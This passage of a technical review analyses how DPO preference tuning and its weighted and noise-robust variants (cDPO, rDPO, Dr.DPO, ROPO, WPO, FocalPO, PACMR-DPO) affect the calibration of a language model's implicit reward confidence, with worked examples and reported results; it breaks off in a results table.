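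Some datasets would cause the drift even with unlimited labels. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the chosen answer in each pair was the correct label from the supervised training data. The rejected answer was a random wrong option or, on the mathematics and trivia tasks, an empty string. The chosen answer is better by construction, so the preference rate is 1 and the calibrated margin is infinite. This may well have contributed to the overconfidence the study found, although the paper attributes it to reward exploitation and measured the model's confidence in its own answers.

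### When the model can't express the right rewards

Memorised labels are a problem of too much flexibility. Gopalan and colleagues study too little. They assume unlimited clean data from the Bradley-Terry model and a language model that can represent only some of the possible reward functions. DPO then picks, among the implicit rewards the model can express, the one that minimises

Σ n(A, B) × KL(P_true(A over B) ‖ P_model(A over B)),

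where the sum runs over all pairs of answers, n(A, B) is the number of times the data compare A with B, and each KL divergence is between two yes-or-no probabilities.

A pair's average log loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence between the true preference rate and the model's confidence. For example, the excess is 1.39 − 0.61 = 0.78 when the model's confidence is 0.99 and the true rate is 0.70. If the model can express the true reward, this divergence can be zero for every pair, and the confidences then match the true rates. If it can't, the result is a compromise in which the most frequently compared pairs count most.

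Their toy example with three answers and one adjustable number, in which nearly all comparisons are between the first answer and the third, shows how much depends on the counts. The last column of the table applies the same formula to equal counts:

| Preference | True rate | Confidence, nearly all comparisons first against third | Confidence, equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over third | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
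| Second over first | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Second over third | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The tuned model reverses both preferences that involve the best answer when trained on the lopsided data, and the remaining preference when trained on equal counts. No value of the adjustable number gets all three preferences right, so the counts determine which errors the model makes. With the lopsided data, the tuned model also gives worse answers on average than the reference model.

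In the lopsided case, the model would still pass a calibration test on held-out data, because a random split of the same dataset would consist almost entirely of comparisons between the first and third answers, where its confidence is right. The evaluator would see the reversed preferences only by deliberately including the rare comparisons.

Razin and colleagues trained much larger models, which fitted nearly all of their training pairs. This suggests that lack of capacity isn't the main problem in real networks. The shared parameters matter more for answers outside the training set, because what the network learns from one pair determines its margins on others.

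### New answers and the role of wording

Implicit reward models tend to rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than explicit reward models do. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two types did about equally well on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

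Huang and colleagues found a similar result with summaries of Reddit posts. They trained DPO and explicit reward models on the same pairs in the same order, and DPO had lower validation accuracy at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. Much of the validation set came from combinations of models not in the training set. They suspected that DPO is harder to optimise because it must change the probabilities of many tokens to produce a change in reward that an explicit model can make in its final linear layer.

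Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to wording. They analyze how one training step on a pair of answers changes the reward of another answer. For an explicit model with fixed internal representations, the change is proportional to how much more similar that answer's representation is to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. These representations largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer should gain reward too.

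For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from the training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves:

[1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − (probability of the new token in the training context) − (probability of the training token in the new context) + (overlap of the two next-token distributions).

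The overlap is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the products of the two probabilities.

Suppose a model would continue both contexts with "yes" or "certainly", each with probability one half. If the chosen and new answers both have "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the new answer has "certainly" instead, it is −0.5. So a step that rewards "yes" lowers "certainly" by as much as it raises "yes", although the words mean the same thing. This matters because the two words compete for the same position in the sentence, and an implicit reward is computed from their probabilities there.

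They tested this on statements about personality that a model can agree or disagree with. In training, every chosen answer expressed agreement in one of four wordings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", while every rejected answer expressed disagreement. They trained four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters as both types of reward model, then tested them on the original answers and on new wordings such as "My response would be absolutely".

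Both the explicit and implicit reward models ranked all the original answers correctly, even for new statements. On wordings that weren't in the training set, the explicit models still got 100% right, but the implicit models got only about 2%. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference. Random guessing would score 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank disagreement higher in the new wordings.

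The results on ordinary data are less extreme. These are averages over six language models:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, implicit | Normalised margin, explicit | Normalised margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
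| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, mathematics | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, code | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, mathematics | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

RewardMATH is a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. After training on it, the explicit reward models almost perfectly ranked RewardBench solutions written in a different style, while the implicit ones did little better than chance. But among models trained on general chat, the implicit ones did much better than the explicit ones on RewardBench mathematics. Razin and colleagues did not determine why.

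The ten-point gap on UltraFeedback itself conflicts with the near-tie that Lin and colleagues found on held-out pairs. The small training set and five passes may explain the difference, since they make the model more likely to memorise wording.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit rewards do worse because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point in a graph once. The implicit rewards picked the valid cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the same models generated no valid cycles. Removing the reference model from the formula also didn't close the gap on chat data.

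### What accuracy implies about confidence

None of these experiments measured ECE, but accuracy below 50% implies a minimum ECE, because a model's confidence in the answer it favours is never below 0.5. On the new wordings in the personality test, the favoured answer was right in about 2% of pairs, so the ECE must be at least 0.48. By the same reasoning, the minimum is about 0.07 for the implicit rewards trained on RewardMATH and tested on paraphrased chat answers.

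Accuracy above 50% gives no such lower bound, because a model with low accuracy can still be calibrated if its confidence is equally low. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case, in which all answers are one token long and the test answers use tokens that did not appear in training. The implicit margin then stays at exactly zero, so the model's confidence is 0.5, which matches its inability to distinguish the better answer.

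The normalised margins can't establish whether confidence is calibrated. They are the average absolute difference between the two rewards, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards in the test set. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the margins unchanged but raise a confidence of 0.60 to 0.98. The standard deviation also includes differences between prompts, which are meaningless for implicit rewards because the zero point varies from prompt to prompt. The smaller margins may partly reflect this variation.

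To be calibrated on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, models that had reached a confidence of at least 0.96 on their training pairs would need to average about 0.65 on new pairs. Margins usually shrink on unfamiliar data, but nothing in the loss makes them shrink by the right amount. *RewardUQ* found low ECE for DPO models, which shows that calibration is achievable when someone selects the training settings for it. Without that selection, models seem more likely to be overconfident than calibrated after several passes over data with one label per pair.

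## How do weights set from the data change the learned confidence?

Many developers multiply each preference pair's loss by a weight, so that clear preferences, trusted annotators or important subjects count for more. The effect on the model's confidence depends mainly on whether the pair would have had the same weight if the other answer had won. If so, weighting leaves the ideal margin unchanged, although it can still change a real model's confidence. If not, weighting changes the ideal margin, even with unlimited data.

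### Adding the log of the weight ratio

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the size of this shift. Take one pair, and let q be the share of its labels that favour answer A over answer B. Give each label for A the weight w_A and each label for B the weight w_B. At margin m, the average loss is

L(m) = −q w_A log σ(m) − (1 − q) w_B log σ(−m).

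Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ(m) / (1 − σ(m)) = q w_A / [(1 − q) w_B],

and taking logarithms gives

m = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(w_A/w_B).

The best margin is the log-odds of the labels plus the log of the weight ratio. Suppose 70% of labels favour A and each counts twice as much as a label for B. The weighted totals are 1.4 and 0.3, so the confidence in A is 1.4/1.7 = 0.82, and the margin rises from 0.85 to 1.54. With the same weights, an even split gives a confidence of 0.67 and a 90% preference gives 0.95. If labels for B count twice as much instead, the 70% preference gives 0.54, and at any ratio above 7 to 3 in B's favour, the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

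When labels for the same answer carry different weights, w_A and w_B are the average weights of the labels for A and for B. A weighting rule that isn't based on the answer chosen can therefore still favour one answer, if labels for that answer tend to have higher weights.

### Weights that ignore the winner

If w_A equals w_B for a given pair, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If this holds for every pair, a sufficiently flexible model with enough labels still learns the right confidence everywhere, even when the weight differs from pair to pair.

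A limited model has to compromise between pairs, and the weights determine where its errors fall. The weights act like the comparison counts in the analysis by Gopalan and colleagues, in which the most frequent comparisons dominate the fit. Suppose a network can't distinguish two equally common groups of pairs, one with a preference rate of 0.6 and the other with 0.9. Without weights, it gives every pair a confidence of 0.75, which is right on average. If each pair in the second group has three times the weight, the confidence rises to (0.6 + 3 × 0.9)/4 = 0.825. On unweighted data, this model is overconfident by 0.075 on average.

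Unequal weights also make a dataset less informative. If half the pairs have weight 3 and half have weight 1, the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 80% as many pairs.

When each pair has only one label, its weight affects how fast its margin grows. Doubling the weight has roughly the same effect on a freely moving margin as doubling the number of training steps. By the time a pair of weight 1 reaches a confidence of 0.95 in its labelled winner, a pair of weight 2 has reached nearly 0.98.

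### Which common schemes depend on the winner?

A useful check is to imagine collecting a pair's labels again and getting the opposite result. If the weight would change, it depends on the winner. Most common schemes have versions of both kinds:

| Basis of the weight | Ignores the winner | Depends on the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | Gap between average ratings from a separate panel | Gap between the ratings that decided the label |
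| Annotator agreement | Agreement among separate annotators | Share of votes behind the recorded majority |
| Length | Total length of both answers | Length of the chosen answer |
| Current model's probabilities | Product of both answers' probabilities | Probability of the chosen answer alone |
| Domain or group | Subject of the prompt | Type of answer that won, or the annotator's group |

Rating gaps can differ between raters of the same pair, which is easy to miss, so weighting labels by them can change the learned confidence. Suppose 70 people rate A higher than B, by two points on average, and 30 rate B higher, by one point. Weighting each label by its gap gives the labels for A twice the average weight, which raises the confidence in A from 0.70 to 0.82. A designer may want strong preferences to count for more, but the confidence would no longer predict the share of people who prefer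 A.

Agreement weights have a similar problem. Suppose five annotators judge each pair, and the dataset keeps the majority's choice and weights it by its share of the votes. If the true rate of preferring response A is 0.70, majority labels alone give a confidence of 0.84. The weights raise this to 0.86 because majorities for A tend to be larger than majorities for B. Weighting by the lead in votes (5 for a unanimous result, 1 for a three-to-two split) raises it to 0.91.

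Keeping all five votes and giving each the same agreement weight doesn't fully remove the shift in learned confidence. Samples that happen to lean toward A are more often lopsided, so they get more weight, and the learned confidence is 0.73. To avoid the shift entirely, the weight has to come from judgements that aren't also used as labels.

Weights that correct for length often depend on which answer won. A developer who thinks people overrate long answers might halve the weight of pairs in which the longer answer won. If the longer answer wins 70% of the time, the model's confidence in it falls from 0.70 to 0.54. The lower figure may be a better estimate of quality, but it underestimates how often people choose the longer answer.

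Reducing one bias can also increase another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an explicit reward model and a length penalty. Its answers became shorter but sounded more certain, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. They also surveyed 30 published mitigation methods and found none with enough reported evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Their training experiment did not measure preference confidence, so it suggests a risk for length weights in DPO but is not direct evidence of one.

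Weighting pairs by the subject of the prompt, such as tripling the weight of all medical questions, doesn't change the ideal margins because the weights don't depend on which response won. Tripling the weight of only the pairs in which a refusal won raises the ideal confidence in refusals. Weighting annotators by group changes whose preferences the model learns. If half of the annotators prefer A at a rate of 0.9 and the other half at 0.5, doubling the first half's weight raises the confidence in A from 0.70 to 0.77. That is accurate for a population in which the first group is twice the size of the second, but too high for the original one.

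### Weighting by what the current model would write

Public preference datasets mostly contain answers written by other models. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) try to make such data resemble answers from the model in training. If we sampled pairs of answers from the current model and kept only those labelled in the dataset, each labelled pair would appear in proportion to the product of its two answers' probabilities under that model. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) therefore weights each pair based on that product.

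The probability of a whole answer is too small and variable to be a practical weight. WPO instead takes the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and divides it by a similar mean of the probabilities expected for sampled tokens. It then multiplies the results for the two answers to get the pair's weight. This weight is the same whichever answer won, so WPO does not shift the ideal margin. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO changes the relative contribution of pairs but keeps DPO's objective for the margin.

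The training code treats the weight as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise, the model could lower its loss by making difficult pairs improbable. From the second pass over the data, the product of the two responses' probabilities may start to depend on the label, because training on the label has already changed both.

WPO's weights do affect where a limited model makes errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a proper correction would divide an answer's probability under the current model by its probability under the original model, which produced the data. Without this division, answers that the original model often wrote have too much influence, because they are common in the data and tend to get high weights. With or without it, errors are more likely on answers that the current model rarely writes. These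 errors matter less for choosing among the model's own answers than for judging answers from other systems.

Zhou and colleagues also tested one-sided versions, whose weights depend on which answer wins. Suppose the weight factor is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and 70% of people prefer A. Using only the chosen answer's factor makes A's wins count 1.5 times as much as B's, which gives a confidence of 0.78 in A. Using only the rejected answer's factor makes B's wins count 1.5 times as much as A's, which gives 0.61. In the experiments, weighting by the rejected answer did about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the chosen answer did worse than plain DPO in most settings.

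These results are win rates and benchmark scores. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 24.4% with full WPO and 20.6% with DPO. The results show that WPO improved the answers, but they don't measure how accurate each version's confidence is.

### Correcting for flipped labels

Some methods change the loss to undo errors in the labels. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, but 10% of labels get flipped at random. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that plain DPO learns this lower figure.

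Weights could restore the correct confidence if, under the margin formula, labels for A counted (0.70/0.30)/(0.66/0.34) = 1.20 times as much as labels for B. But the required ratio is 1.98 for a 90% preference and 1 for an even split, so no single ratio works for every pair. Calculating the right ratio for a pair requires its true preference rate, which training is supposed to estimate.

Two simpler methods need only the flip rate, ε. In both, ℓ(recorded) is the DPO loss for the label as given, and ℓ(reversed) is the loss for the opposite label. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing:

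(1 − ε) ℓ(recorded) + ε ℓ(reversed).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a different loss, called rDPO:

[(1 − ε) ℓ(recorded) − ε ℓ(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

With many labels per pair, cDPO moves the confidence in the wrong direction. It treats each label as if it had a further 10% chance of being wrong, so the ideal confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.63. rDPO instead subtracts the loss for the reversed label, which raises the ideal confidence to (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.70. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the rDPO loss on flipped labels equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean ones.

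rDPO's correction for flipped labels makes training noisier. In the rDPO paper's analysis, when a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO would need with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much at 40%.

It also depends on knowing ε. If the true flip rate is 10% and the developer sets ε to 0.2, the ideal confidence for the 70% pair becomes 0.77. If the labels are clean and 95% of people prefer A, setting ε to 0.1 gives a target of 1.06. A probability can't exceed 1, so the margin grows without limit.

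Developers can't determine ε from the labels. If 66% of labels favor one answer, the true preference could be 70% with 10% of labels flipped, or 66% with none flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, checked how accurately the implicit reward ranked test pairs, and chose 0.1. Ranking accuracy is weak evidence for calibration because, in the ideal case, the same answer ranks higher for every ε below one half.

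*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove this uncertainty, because people are subjective and can judge the same pair differently at different times. Its method starts from an estimated preference rate for each pair and makes training robust to errors in that estimate.

### What smoothing gains with one label per pair

The comparison changes if each pair has one label and the model memorises it. The margin keeps growing under plain DPO, but under cDPO with ε = 0.1 it stops at 2.20, where the confidence in the recorded winner is 0.90. If the margin goes any higher, the gradient pushes it back down.

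If many pairs have a true rate of 0.70 and a flip rate of 10%, a new person agrees with the recorded label 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3 = 56% of the time. The cDPO model is overconfident by 0.34, compared with up to 0.44 for plain DPO. Its log loss against new labels is 1.06, compared with 2.01 for a DPO model that has reached a confidence of 0.99. Smoothing makes the error much less severe, but always answering 0.5 would give a lower loss, 0.69.

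Raising ε to 0.44 would make the average confidence match the 56% agreement rate, but the model would still favour the less popular answer in 34% of pairs. A single ε also can't suit pairs with different preference rates.

Memorisation makes rDPO worse than plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 when ε = 0.1, to plain DPO's upward push of 1 − σ(m) on a margin m. At a margin of 6, the total push is about 50 times as strong as in plain DPO, and it never falls to zero as the margin grows. Over many labels, the extra pushes in opposite directions produce the right correction, but a memorised pair with one label is pushed in only one direction.

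### Dr.DPO and ROPO

Other methods try to reduce the influence of suspicious labels. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr.DPO, with the loss

−β′ log(average of exp(log σ(margin)/β′)),

where each margin is that of the labelled winner over the loser. Differentiating this loss gives each pair a weight proportional to σ(margin)^(1/β′). A pair therefore counts for more when the model already agrees with its label. Focal weights, by contrast, emphasise pairs that the model gets wrong.

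A weight of this kind depends on the winner, and its log ratio is m/β′. Substituting that into the formula for the best margin gives

m = log(q/(1 − q)) × β′/(β′ − 1)

when β′ is above 1. At β′ = 2, the log-odds double, so a label share of 0.66 becomes a confidence of 0.79. At β′ = 1 or below, the ideal confidence is 1 for any answer with a majority of the labels. Only as β′ becomes very large does Dr.DPO approach plain DPO. Wu and colleagues describe β′ = 0.5 as a conservative setting because it discounts doubtful pairs, but it is extreme in terms of confidence.

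ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, also reduces the gradient when the model strongly disagrees with a label. Its loss combines the DPO loss with a regulariser, σ(−margin), that has α times as much weight. They prove that the regulariser alone gives a confidence of 1 to any answer that more than half of people prefer, even with flipped labels, as long as the flip rate is below one half. Flips below that rate therefore don't change the solution, but the solution treats a 55% preference the same as a 95% one.

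Liang and colleagues use α = 14 in most of their experiments. With that setting, the full loss gives our 70% pair an ideal confidence of 0.93. They keep part of the DPO loss because its softer probabilities could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) proposes a related method that maximises the average probability given to the labelled winner. Without its separate regularisation terms, this method has the same all-or-nothing solution.

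| Method | Ideal confidence, many labels | Confidence in a memorised single label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.66 | Rises toward 1 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.63 | Stops at 0.90 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.70 | Rises toward 1, with a stronger push |
| Dr.DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.79 | Rises toward 1 |
| ROPO loss, α = 14 | 0.93 | Rises toward 1 |

The table assumes a true rate of 0.70, 10% flipped labels and a flexible model. It omits ROPO's filtering step, which discards the pairs with the largest losses and so can make the remaining labels more one-sided.

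In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, 60% of the pairs in the top fifth by ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% in the top fifth by DPO loss. The filter was useful for finding these artificial errors. But an honest label from someone with a minority preference also has a large loss, and the method cannot distinguish it from a flipped one.

### Learning the weights

Qu and colleagues set the weights with a second optimisation. An inner step trains the language model on noisy, weighted labels, and an outer step adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does well on clean labels. They prove that the best weights make the inner model's margin equal the log-odds of the true preference rate, which means that the log ratio of the weights exactly cancels the shift caused by label errors.

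The theorem assumes unlimited data and lets the margin and both weights of every pair vary freely. It also assumes that the clean set could include any pair and that a pair's true label doesn't affect whether it is selected. Under these conditions, a developer could train on the clean labels alone. In practice, the hope is that a weighting rule learned from a few clean pairs also works on many noisy ones.

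The practical method, PACMR-DPO, doesn't use clean labels. A small network sets each weight from the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards. For the outer step, the method translates the prompt into Chinese and back into English. If the language model's confidence in either answer is at least 0.60 on the original prompt, the method treats that answer as correct for the back-translated prompt.

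This removes the theorem's link to calibration. The outer loss treats a label with a confidence of 0.60 as certain, so it keeps falling as the margin on the translated prompt grows. A model that consistently favours the wrong answer also gets a low loss.

The experiments trained Llama-2-7B for one pass over each of two datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and HH (Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues). GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts. The table shows each method's win rate. Ties count as neither wins nor losses, so a method can beat DPO overall with a win rate below 50%.

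| Dataset | Flipped labels | cDPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO | PACMR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 14.1 | 45.4 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| TL;DR | 30% | 11.1 | 53.6 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| TL;DR | 40% | 11.0 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 61.1 |
| HH | 20% | 18.6 | 44.5 | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| HH | 30% | 14.4 | 49.9 | 60.6 | 74.0 |
| HH | 40% | 13.1 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 40.6 |

PACMR-DPO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. A version that learned its weights from clean labels did about as well, with win rates of 62.6% on TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped and 73.4% on HH with 30% flipped. Replacing the learned weights with the fixed rule σ(margin) gave mixed results, with win rates on TL;DR of 61.5% at 30% flips but only 49.4% at 40%. The fixed rule has the same all-or-nothing solution as Dr.DPO at β′ = 1.

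The learned weights were lower, on average, for flipped labels than for intact ones. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for intact labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH with 40% flips, the averages were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

Suppose the TL;DR weights are applied to a pair in which A's true preference rate is 0.70. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers A's share to 0.62. If the weights depended only on whether a label was flipped, they would raise the ideal confidence to 0.66, about half of the needed correction. But the weighting network takes only implicit rewards as input, so it may also give low weights to unflipped labels that favor B. That would raise the confidence further, possibly past 0.70, but we can't determine by how much from the reported averages.

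### Why win rates don't settle the question

No published study appears to compare ECE across these methods. The main results for WPO, ROPO and PACMR-DPO are win rates and benchmark scores. Chowdhury and colleagues also report rewards and the ranking accuracy of implicit rewards, neither of which measures calibration.

Win rates may even favour methods that exaggerate preferences. On TL;DR with 20% flips, wins minus losses against DPO were −22 percentage points for cDPO, +33 for rDPO and +44 for Dr.DPO. With ε set to the flip rate and β′ = 2, the ideal confidences for a 70% pair would follow the same order, at 0.57 for cDPO, 0.62 for DPO, 0.70 for rDPO and 0.73 for Dr.DPO. At a fixed β, larger margins mean the model has moved further from its reference, and the judge may simply have preferred the models that moved further. Lowering β in plain DPO could have a similar effect, so a fair comparison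 would tune β separately for each method.

The clearest success for rDPO has a related limitation, because the test could not penalise a method for being too confident. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. Before the flips, a sentiment classifier had chosen the winner of every pair, and the dataset kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The true preference rate was therefore 1 for every pair, so full confidence in the original winner was correct.

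## How do weights set from the model's own confidence change it?

Some methods compute a pair's weight from the current confidence of the model being trained in the labelled winner, so the weight depends on which response is labelled the winner. If the model's confidence in A is 0.8, a label for A gets the weight for 0.8 and a label for B gets the weight for 0.2. The log of the ratio of these two weights shifts the ideal margin, and the ratio changes as the margin moves.

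### The weight inside plain DPO

Plain DPO already has a factor of this kind. Write p for the model's confidence in the labelled winner. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × (1 − p) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

Misranked pairs change the model most because the factor 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in the winner, is larger for them. The factor is 0.95 when p is 0.05, and 0.05 when p is 0.95.

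This emphasis doesn't harm calibration. The factor is the slope of the log loss, which is a proper loss, so the upward pushes from labels for A and the downward pushes from labels for B cancel when the model's confidence in A equals A's preference rate η.

The same balance works for any other rule. Let s(m) be the strength of the push when the winner's current margin is m. With many labels and a flexible model, the margin of A over B settles where η s(m) = (1 − η) s(−m), or

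log(η/(1 − η)) = log(s(−m)/s(m)).

For plain DPO, the right-hand side is m, so the margin equals the true log-odds. Without the factor 1 − p, the push is the same at every margin and the right-hand side is always zero, so even a 51% majority makes the margin grow without limit. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor can make the language model degenerate, and the lack of a balance point may be part of the reason.

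### Focal weights and underconfidence

Researchers first used focal loss to detect objects in images. To focus training on hard examples, it multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. At γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01 and one with p = 0.1 gets 0.81.

In DPO, the effect depends on a detail of the training code. If the code treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, the push becomes (1 − p)^(1+γ). The ratio s(−m)/s(m) is then exp((1 + γ)m), and the balance formula gives

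m = log(η/(1 − η)) / (1 + γ).

The model learns the true log-odds divided by 1 + γ. At γ = 2, a 70% preference has a margin of 0.28 instead of 0.85, which implies a probability of 57%.

If the gradient also passes through the weight, the model minimises the focal loss itself. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved that, for classifiers in general, the minimiser still picks the most probable class but gives it the wrong probability. With two classes, this probability is too low for every γ above zero, except when the true probability is 0, one half or 1.

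They also give a formula that recovers the true probability from the reported one. For a preference pair it reads

η = h(p) / [h(p) + h(1 − p)], with h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v],

where p is now the confidence in the first answer. At γ = 2 and p = 0.58, h(p) is 1.31 and h(1 − p) is 0.55, which gives η = 0.70. A 70% preference therefore comes out as 0.58, almost the same as in the version with a constant weight.

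This closeness is expected, because the recovery formula nearly amounts to multiplying the reported log-odds by a fixed number, as Komisarenko and Kull (2024) show in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*. The multiplier lies between γ + 1 − log(γ + 1)/2 and γ + 1, or between 2.45 and 3 at γ = 2. The upper limit is exactly the correction that the constant-weight version needs.

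### When underconfidence helps

Image classifiers trained with focal loss are often better calibrated on new data than those trained with log loss. According to both papers, this is because networks that overfit become overconfident and focal loss makes them less confident, so the two errors can cancel.

The experiments by Charoenphakdee and colleagues fit this account. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for the smallest network and 2 for the largest. When they cut the training data to a tenth, the best value for the largest network rose to 3. Applying the recovery formula on CIFAR10 made calibration worse because it removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the overfitting. The formula helped on SVHN, a larger set of house-number photographs. Uncorrected focal loss did worse than log loss on most of 30 further datasets.

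Training for several passes on preference data with one label per pair can cause the same overfitting. Suppose a pair's margin starts at zero and can grow freely, as it can when the model memorises the pair. By the time plain DPO reaches a confidence of 0.95 in the labelled winner, DPO with a focal weight (γ = 2, treated as a constant when taking the gradient) has reached only 0.73. Part of the gap comes from slower training, because the weight is one quarter at p = 0.5. With four times the learning rate, the focal version would reach 0.83 in the same time.

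The margin still grows without limit, but a focal weight could lower the ECE of a heavily overfitted DPO model. A model trained for a single pass may already be close to calibrated, and the same weight would probably make it underconfident. The best γ depends on how much the model overfits, so a developer would have to find it by measuring calibration.

Some explicit reward models are already trained with focal weights. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) combines the focal weight (1 − p)^γ with a second weight based on how strong each preference was. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its overall accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, was 71.1%, compared with 67.3% for simpler designs. Those designs were trained with the same objective, so the comparison doesn't show whether the focal weight helped.

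### FocalPO favours pairs already ranked correctly

In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reverse focal loss by giving more weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. They do this because earlier work found that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model misranks at the start. Their first formula uses the weight (1 − p)^(−γ), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct ranking, but it often produced undefined gradients. They therefore train with p^γ, which they present as an approximation.

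The paper does not derive the ideal confidence. If the weight is treated as a constant when taking the gradient, p^γ is the same weight as in Dr.DPO with γ = 1/β′. It therefore divides the log-odds of the preference by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.5, a 70% preference becomes 0.84, and at γ = 1, any majority leads to certainty. The first formula has the same effect because the ratio of the weight on a label for A to the weight on a label for B is the same.

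When γ is above 1, the outcome depends on the model's initial confidence. With γ = 2 and a 70% preference for A, the model's confidence in A goes to 1 if it starts above 0.30 and to 0 if it starts below.

FocalPO's actual gradient passes through the weight, and the push on the margin is

p^γ × (1 − p) × (1 + γ log p).

The last factor turns negative when p falls below exp(−1/γ). Training on a label for an answer to which the model assigns an extremely low probability then lowers that probability further. For the same reason, the average loss over many labels tends to zero as the confidence in A approaches either 0 or 1, so any optimum in between is only local.

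How much this matters depends on γ. Liu and colleagues fix it at 0.05 for FocalPO, which puts the local optimum for a 70% preference at 0.72. The loss would begin to fall again only after the margin passed about 20, so a real run is unlikely to move beyond this optimum. At γ = 0.2, the local optimum for a 70% preference would be 0.82, and a 90% preference would have no local optimum. The one for a 70% preference disappears at a γ of about 0.25.

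FocalPO as trained is thus a mild change to DPO. By the paper's formula, the gradient weight peaks at a margin of −2.2, where the model's confidence in the labelled winner is 0.10, although the paper describes the gradient as bell-shaped with the highest weights on pairs whose margins are close to zero. Misranked pairs still get more weight than correctly ranked ones, but the gap is smaller than in plain DPO. A pair at a margin of −2 gets a weight of 0.71 and a pair at +2 gets 0.12, compared with 0.88 and 0.12 in plain DPO.

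The results are better than one would expect from such a small change. The table shows win rates, with those on AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B), AlpacaEval 2 | 48.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
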